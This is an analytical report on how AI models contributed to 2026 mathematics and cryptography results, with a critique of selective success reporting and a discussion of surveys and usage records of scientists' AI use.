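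OpenAI (2026) reports that it ran a general-purpose model on a collection of Erdős problems. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), says that the model produced the mathematics "in one shot" and that people then used OpenAI's coding agent to improve the presentation. These nine mathematicians wrote a simpler proof. The model gave no value for δ. One version of the simpler proof gives about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, and Will Sawin, one of the nine, later showed that 0.014 works.

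The novelty of the idea is harder to judge. The proof depends on methods number theorists already had, and Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, criticizes the model's paper for not citing closely related work. Bubeck told Scientific American, in *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, that the model hadn't invented anything fundamentally new. But nobody had combined these methods to answer Erdős's question. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, explains that a mathematician would have had to spend serious time trying to disprove a conjecture Erdős believed, persist with unfamiliar number systems, and know the right part of number theory.

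Wood thinks a similar group of experts would have found a counterexample if they had looked for one together, though they had no reason to. Jacob Tsimerman's experience suggests finding one might not have been so easy. He had briefly looked for a counterexample using number systems of bounded dimension. He thought of increasing the dimension but found it "very scary", since such attempts often fail.

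Timothy Gowers proposes measuring a proof's difficulty by how many hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. If the shortest sufficient hints take k bits and the expert then needs time t, the difficulty is roughly 2ᵏ + t, because the expert could instead try every possible sequence of hints. Ten bits allow 1,024 sequences, and 40 bits allow about a trillion. For the unit distance proof, "look for a counterexample" is a one-bit hint, though a surprising one. Gowers suspects that this proof needs few hints, but he calls this wild speculation, and testing it would require experts who haven't seen the proof.

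The report's main weakness is that it omits how many Erdős problems OpenAI tried and how many wrong proofs the model produced. OpenAI did later measure how often its models solve this problem with different amounts of computing. These rates are useful for planning, but OpenAI picked the problem because a model had already solved it, so they are weak evidence of how often the models would solve another Erdős problem.

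### The Jacobian conjecture

Two months later, an AI model found another counterexample, this time to the Jacobian conjecture. As Tao (2026) explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, the conjecture was that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse whenever its Jacobian determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere. This determinant measures how much the map stretches a small area. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y) has determinant 1 everywhere, and the polynomial map that sends (x, y) to (x − y², y) undoes it.

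Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a three-dimensional map that is a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. According to Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'*, he found it using the company's model Claude Fable 5. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) gives a fuller record. The announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Fable with work leading to the map.

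The phrase "work leading to the map" could mean that Fable did nearly everything or that Alpöge guided it closely. It is much clearer how to check the result. A reader can calculate the determinant and show that the map sends two different points to the same place, which rules out an inverse. Ramos and colleagues confirmed the result with the proof checker Isabelle, and others confirmed it with another proof checker, Lean, on the day of the announcement.

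Tao notes that the map is extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search. A polynomial of degree three in three variables has 20 coefficients, so a map made of three has 60. Even if each coefficient can only be −1, 0 or 1, there are 3⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10²⁸, maps to try, and a counterexample need not be among them. Somebody or something must have narrowed the search, and whether Fable did so matters a great deal for the record of AI contributions.

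### The attack on HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, used to verify that data is authentic. It was designed to resist future quantum computers and was a candidate for a US standard. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Claude Mythos Preview found it while working with one researcher. The attack did not affect any system in use.

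The work took about 60 hours and $100,000 in usage costs, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026). People mainly managed the project and verified computations, contributing little cryptographic expertise. The model therefore seems to have had the idea and carried out the analysis.

But the prompts show that the researcher contributed persistence too. Willison (2026) quotes some from the project, which also found an attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. In them, the researcher complains that the models "tend to think it is impossible" and so don't try, refuses to change targets, and insists on a result worth publishing. Writing these prompts required no knowledge of cryptography, only a belief that the search was worth continuing. As with the black-hole symmetries, a user who accepted the model's first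 discouraging answer might have got nothing.

Leiden University, where some of HAWK's designers work, accepts in *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that HAWK has a weakness. It is not unusual to find a weakness in a candidate standard. The Quantum Insider mentions an earlier candidate that researchers broke on a laptop in about an hour, though HAWK had survived two years of expert review. The cryptography blog post *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) calls the HAWK and AES results "very different in quality", so they shouldn't count as two equal successes.

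The $100,000 is the cost of one successful attack. The average cost of finding a weakness would also have to include the money spent on schemes the model failed to break.

### An old technique and a new search

The division of labour is clearer in the search for unusual elliptic curves. These curves have equations of the form y² = x³ + ax + b, and mathematicians want to know which points on them have fractions as coordinates. The curve y² = x³ − 2 contains the point (3, 5), since 25 = 27 − 2. The tangent at that point meets the curve again at (1.29, 0.383), and repeating such constructions produces infinitely many more points. A curve's rank is the number of independent starting points needed to produce all its points with fractional coordinates in this way.

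High ranks are very rare. Noam Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and he and Zev Klagsbrun reached 29 in 2024. In August 2026, Alpöge and the engineer Ava Howell announced curves of rank at least 30 and then 31. Bischoff reports in *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve* that Claude beat the old record in days. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, others have since used AI to find thousands of curves at those two levels and three of rank at least 32.

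All of the new curves come from slicing a particular surface in the right way, a technique that Elkies pioneered in 2006. The mathematician Andrej Dujella calls AI "a real participant in the search" but points out that a human constructed the surface two decades ago. Elkies had the main idea behind the record, and people and AI systems did the searching. Samuel Li, a chip engineer and amateur number theorist, added to the idea by finding several more surfaces that work.

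Li estimates that he and others have searched about 10¹⁹ curves, of which roughly one in three billion billion had a rank of at least 32. This rate reflects how rare such curves are more than how good AI is at mathematics, because almost all of the failures are routine calculations. Lewis Combes, who helped to find one of the rank-32 curves, had half-expected a new record every week, which would have suggested that somebody had a general method. The records didn't keep coming, and nobody seems to know how to prove whether ranks have a limit.

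### 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical papers by an internal model and also said how many problems it had tried. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the papers form 372 groups and that the model had received about 4,000 problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, went through the release. Their percentages give these approximate counts:

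| | Number | Share of problems tried |
|---|---|---|
| Problems tried | 4,000 | 100% |
| Problems with published results | 372 | 9.3% |
| Problems solved completely | 234 | 5.9% |
| Problems solved only in special cases | 100 | 2.5% |
| Results with a complete Lean proof | 156 | 3.9% |

In one of the papers, the model answered a version of Hilbert's tenth problem by proving that no algorithm can always tell whether an equation has a solution in fractions. Another paper gives a proof that is a large step towards the Riemann hypothesis, which was still open at the time.

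OpenAI chose the problems, and the model seems to have done most of the remaining work. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. Lean checked some of the proofs, and mathematicians began to read the others. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. Leech and colleagues say that repairs are normal in mathematics at this level, and 17 faults among 372 results is not many. But 17 is a minimum, because nobody could read 722 papers carefully in four days.

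Gowers suggested in May that AI might have an advantage with counterexamples and other problems that need few hints. The unit distance and Jacobian results were both counterexamples, but only 78 of the 372 results in the October release were, and most of the others proved general statements. Gowers had expected AI to move on to harder kinds of problem, and it seems to have done so, though nobody has measured how many hints the new proofs would need.

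OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computing time for a result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If each failed attempt took as long, the model used 12,000 hours in all, or about 32 hours for each of the 372 problems with results and 51 hours for each complete solution. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the price of three hours at $100 to $1,000. Including failed attempts, a result would then cost about $1,100 to $11,000, which is still cheap for solving an open problem.

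Costs can look much lower when they are reported only for successes. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* put the cost of finding ten solutions at about $2,000 in total, or $200 each, but this covers only the problems that the model solved. By contrast, TechSpot reports that OpenAI spent millions of dollars on computing for its earlier solution of the Navier–Stokes problem.

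### Counting the failures

The Jacobian counterexample would be just as valid if Fable had failed at 10,000 other problems first, so it shows what is possible but not how likely Fable is to solve the next problem.

Suppose 100 research groups each give a model 20 open problems, and it solves one in 200. The groups will have about ten successes to report and will probably say little about the other 1,990 attempts. If a single group gives a different model 20 problems and it solves half of them, there will also be ten successes to report. Someone who reads only about the successes can't tell the two models apart, although the second is 100 times as reliable. Wood makes a similar point about the unit distance proof, which doesn't show "all the times AI has claimed to have a proof" and been wrong.

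The October release states how many problems OpenAI tried, but the success rate still depends on which problems were on the list. OpenAI published results on about 9% of the problems it tried, whereas one of its earlier announcements had reported a rate of 45%, according to Leech and colleagues. The lists or the rules for counting a success probably differed, since the model is very unlikely to have become five times worse. A mathematician who wants to apply either rate to a new problem also needs to know which list the problem resembles. It would help if OpenAI published all 4,000 problems, sorted by field and by how long people had worked on them.

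Outsiders can't measure the rate because they don't have access to the model. OpenAI released prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results, so it is hard to see where most of the ideas came from. A group of leading mathematicians had asked AI developers to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models. OpenAI replied that it needs such tests to develop better tools for science, and said it was working to release the model.

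A fixed list of problems, chosen before anyone knows which ones a model can solve, avoids much of this trouble. First Proof is one such list, and OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes running an internal model on all ten of First Proof's February problems. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes another list, made up of open problems. Epoch AI tests leading models around the time of their release, running each four times on every problem with the same tools and a limit on how much it can write. A mathematician must confirm a solution before it counts towards the headline total.

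The number of attempts on each problem matters as much as the number of problems. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it has a 4% chance of solving it in four attempts and a 63% chance in 100. A company that reports a solution after 100 attempts may be using a model that would almost certainly fail Epoch AI's test on the same problem. Both results would be correct, but Epoch AI's is more relevant to a scientist who can make only a few attempts.

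## How scientists use AI: usage records and surveys

Usage records include routine uses of AI that people seldom write case reports about, such as explaining a paper or shortening a paragraph. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. All the scientists had free access through OpenAI's ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program.

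### Sorting the messages

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) reports a total of 580,186 messages sent between 20 August and 22 September. That is about 319 per scientist, or nine a day.

To protect the scientists' privacy, an automatic classifier sorted the messages by research activity, and the team saw only the resulting labels. Outside researchers point out in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026), which relays a report from the journal Nature, that nobody could therefore check a sample by hand. Occasional errors matter mainly for small categories. For example, requests for ChatGPT to carry out a whole piece of research by itself made up 0.4% of the messages. If the classifier wrongly put one in every 250 other messages in this category, the measured share would be 0.4% even if nobody had made such a request.

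Reading and learning made up 27.7% of the average scientist's messages, and writing and communication made up 26.9%. *LLMs as Research Tools* (2024), a survey of researchers, found that similar uses were the most common. About 81% of respondents had used language models. They most often reported using them to look for information and edit, and least often to analyse or generate data.

These percentages don't measure how much work ChatGPT did. Polishing an abstract can take ten messages, while a single message to a coding agent can start an hour of programming.

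### Who supplies the idea

Liao and colleagues found that 68% of the scientists used ChatGPT to explore or refine research ideas. A scientist counted towards this figure after sending three such messages, about 1% of the average total, so it shows that the practice is common but not that it is frequent. 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), a Chinese summary of the study, gives this breakdown of the messages about ideas:

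| What the scientist asked for | Share |
|---|---|
| Refinement of an idea the scientist already had | 36% |
| Help with a specific question the scientist supplied | 35% |
| Research questions to investigate | 23% |
| Something else | 6% |

Scientists who are still exploring a direction often ask ChatGPT what to investigate. Once they are developing a specific question, they typically supply it themselves and ask ChatGPT to evaluate or improve it.

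The scientist supplied the idea or question in 71% of these messages, but the records don't show where it came from. ChatGPT may have proposed some of these ideas earlier. Liao told Nature that no one yet knows how many AI-generated ideas end up in papers. The records also contain no ratings of the ideas, unlike the blind reviews by Si and colleagues.

### What a follow-up request reveals

On average, scientists followed up on 31.8% of their requests. Liao and colleagues counted a request as followed up if the next message about a scientific task in the same conversation came within seven days and asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its output.

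This is not an error rate. A scientist may ask for more detail because an answer was good. She may also send nothing after a bad answer because she corrected it herself, gave up, started a new conversation or didn't notice the mistake. Two invented models, each giving 100 answers, show how little the total reveals:

| Invented model | Good answers | Follow-ups to these | Faulty answers | Follow-ups to these | All follow-ups |
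|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 15 | 40 | 17 | 32 |
| B | 90 | 24 | 10 | 8 | 32 |

Model A makes four times as many mistakes as model B, but both have a follow-up rate of 32%. More seriously, 23 of A's faulty answers get no follow-up, so in the records they look the same as answers that satisfied the scientist.

Scientists followed up most often on writing (38%), although GPT-Rosalind did best on LifeSciBench's few communication tasks. One reason may be that people revise acceptable text to suit their taste, which they are less likely to do with a calculation.

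Within the same kind of task, scientists sent more follow-ups when a request needed more scientific expertise. The answers may have been worse, or the scientists may have been more careful. Either way, the follow-ups show that many scientists keep working on an answer after they receive it. In a survey of 251 participants, 45.4% named the time spent checking and correcting output as a difficulty, making it the most common one. OpenAI could learn more about answer quality by asking scientists to rate a random sample of answers, including ones that received no follow-up.

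### Volunteers with high expectations

The survey asked participants to imagine an important discovery in their field that would take ten years without AI. Of the 250 who answered, 97.6% expected it to come sooner with AI. About half expected it three to six years sooner, and 21.6% expected it at least seven years sooner.

In mathematics and statistics, 31% of respondents expected the discovery within three years, compared with 28% in computer science and 10% in engineering. If the 250 answers were spread evenly over the study's seven fields, each percentage would come from about 36 people and have a standard error of 5 to 8 points. The difference between mathematicians and engineers would then probably be real, but the one between mathematicians and computer scientists could easily be due to chance.

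Liao and colleagues also compared three age groups (18–29, 30–39, and 40 and older), because experience and responsibilities may affect how scientists use AI. Level of training seems to matter in physics. Physics Today reports that among recent physics graduates, those with PhDs were more likely than those with bachelor's degrees to use AI to develop machine-learning models and solve complex equations.

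The participants are not typical scientists. They had applied for expanded access to ChatGPT, and those surveyed had also agreed to answer questions about AI. They also seem to be heavy users. OpenAI (2026) counted nearly 8.4 million weekly messages on advanced science and mathematics from nearly 1.3 million users, or six to seven each. The program's participants sent about ten times as many. OpenAI's figure may leave out messages such as requests to edit a paper, which would explain some of the gap.

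All three authors have ties to OpenAI. Shan works there, Liao is a paid contractor, and Chatterji is affiliated with both OpenAI and Duke University. OpenAI published its summary of the study on the same day it announced, in *Broadening access to AI for scientists*, that it would offer free access to as many as 200,000 researchers.

The program could produce much better evidence. OpenAI received more than 13,000 applications in the first wave and decided to fill the initial 10,000 places by lottery, according to its *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026). Chance determined which eligible applicants got in, as in a randomized trial. Comparing the later work of winners and losers would measure the effect of free access, though not of AI itself, because the losers could still pay for a subscription. OpenAI would have to make the comparison before it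 admits most of the losers.

### How much time scientists think they save

Participants in the OpenAI survey estimated that the same work would take 1.9 times as long without AI. The ratio was highest for writing research software, at 2.83, and lowest for administration, at 1.35.

Google's figures are much lower. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) draws on 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models and a survey of over 600 scientists. The scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week. For someone who works 40 hours, the same work would take about 47 hours without AI, or 1.2 times as long. A ratio of 1.9 for the whole week would mean saving 36 hours.

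OpenAI's volunteers may actually save more time because they use ChatGPT heavily. They may also have been thinking mainly of the work they do with AI rather than their whole week. Neither survey timed anyone's work, and Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville told Nature that people, especially AI enthusiasts, are bad at judging their own productivity.

Codreanu and colleagues also found that scientists use specialized models, such as those that predict protein structures, about as much as they use coding assistants. Records from a general chatbot don't show any use of these models.

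### Changes in who does what

Published papers offer evidence that doesn't depend on an AI company's records or on scientists' estimates. In *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work*, Bianchini and Coroama (2026) studied 117,211 papers that the journal PLOS ONE published between 2018 and 2025. The papers list each author's contributions under 14 standard roles, such as software, formal analysis and writing.

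After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the number of people sharing a task fell below its previous trend, especially in developing ideas, carrying out the research and writing. Authors also took on fewer kinds of tasks, and their tasks overlapped less with their colleagues'. For example, two people who once wrote a draft together might now divide the work, with one writing alone and the other doing the analysis.

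That would make sense if ChatGPT were replacing a second person's help. But the study doesn't record which teams used ChatGPT, and other things changed after 2022, including the end of most pandemic restrictions. The changes were concentrated in teams whose members had never worked together. Bianchini and Coroama suggest that established teams find it harder to reorganize, which fits their explanation but doesn't rule out others. The study also doesn't measure whether the papers took less time or were better.

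### Mathematicians who pay for a tool they dislike

OpenAI's mathematicians were the most optimistic group in its survey. A survey of young mathematicians by Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, three graduate students at MIT, found a very different mood. They collected 268 anonymous answers from graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions. Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, gives some of the results:

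| Question | Negative answer | Positive answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying in academic mathematics | About 70% say it has fallen | 9% say it has risen |
| Using AI for research | 55% dislike it | 31% like it |
| Getting a permanent post | 76% expect it to be harder | 7% expect it to be easier |
| Motivation to do research | 77% have less | 10% have more |

According to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), which covers an MIT mathematics department survey, more than 60% of respondents who use AI in their research buy their own subscriptions, and about 17% of all respondents spend $200 a month on ChatGPT's most expensive plan. DeepTech attributes this spending mostly to fear of falling behind in the race to publish.

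Some senior mathematicians have suggested that people could concentrate on explaining proofs that AI has found. More than half of the respondents would rather leave the field than do only that. When asked why they had chosen mathematics, they ranked solving problems third, behind understanding a subject deeply and creating or appreciating beauty.

The survey began as a questionnaire for one department and spread from there, so people who were worried about AI may have been more likely to answer. OpenAI's survey probably has the opposite bias. The two surveys' results don't contradict each other, because a mathematician can expect AI both to speed up discoveries and to leave her without a career.

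### Why use isn't evidence of ability

The young mathematicians show that people may use a tool because their competitors do. Scientists also use AI more for tasks they do often, and they read and write a lot regardless of what ChatGPT is good at.

Even an unreliable model can be worth using if its mistakes are quick to spot. If a request takes three minutes to write and check, and a good answer saves 30 minutes, the model saves time on average when more than one answer in ten is good. Scientists could therefore use a model heavily even if only 20% of its answers were good. An analysis that takes a day to check may not be worth delegating, even to a model that usually gets it right.

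Low use of an AI tool isn't evidence that it can't do the work. PolicyViz's *Many Researchers Use AI. Most Want Their Professional Associations to Help* (2026) cites an early 2026 Anthropic survey of 1,260 social scientists, which found that more than 80% had tried chatbots in their research but only 20% had adopted coding agents. Some of those who hadn't adopted agents may have had little code to write or may not have known what the agents could do.

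Scientists' use of AI seems to be related to what it can do. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) covers about 207,000 research sessions. According to Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), scientists used Claude most where estimates of AI's theoretical capability were high, rather than on the problems they considered hardest. If so, usage records contain relatively few tasks that models would fail, and a model that does well on the tasks scientists give it may do much worse on the rest of their work.

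### Why a faster task may barely speed up a project

If AI speeds up a share f of a project's work by a factor s and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

If AI makes 60% of the work in a 100-day project ten times faster, that work shrinks from 60 days to six. The other 40 days remain, so the project takes 46 days and goes about 2.2 times faster. Even if that work took no time, the project would go only 2.5 times faster.

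| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.25 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 10 |

OpenAI's volunteers estimated a 2.83-fold gain for programming. If programming is a fifth of a project, that gain makes the whole project only 1.15 times faster. Checking AI's work can also use up some of the gain, and ten days of checking would lengthen the 46-day project to 56 days.

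The formula also implies that a ten-year discovery can take three years, as the most optimistic respondents expected, only if the work that AI can't speed up takes no more than three years. That is easier to imagine in mathematics than in engineering, where people have to build and test things, and mathematicians were about three times as likely as engineers to expect this speedup.

AI could also shorten the slow part of a project by helping scientists choose better experiments. If the 40 unchanged days are all laboratory work and better choices halve the number of experiments, the project takes 26 days instead of 46. Of the reasons people gave in OpenAI's survey for expecting faster discovery, 23% were about finding more promising questions and 52% were about finishing tasks faster. The agents in LabBench did worst at choosing experiments.

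Unless scientists get better at choosing which ideas to test, having more ideas may only add to the backlog of untested ones. A laboratory that can test ten hypotheses a month but receives 20 will have 120 untested ones after a year. The scientists whom Codreanu and colleagues surveyed already report a growing backlog of this kind. Among OpenAI's volunteers, 51.8% chose time or staffing as a main limit on their research, 43.8% chose funding, and 25.5% chose the difficulty of validating or reproducing results.
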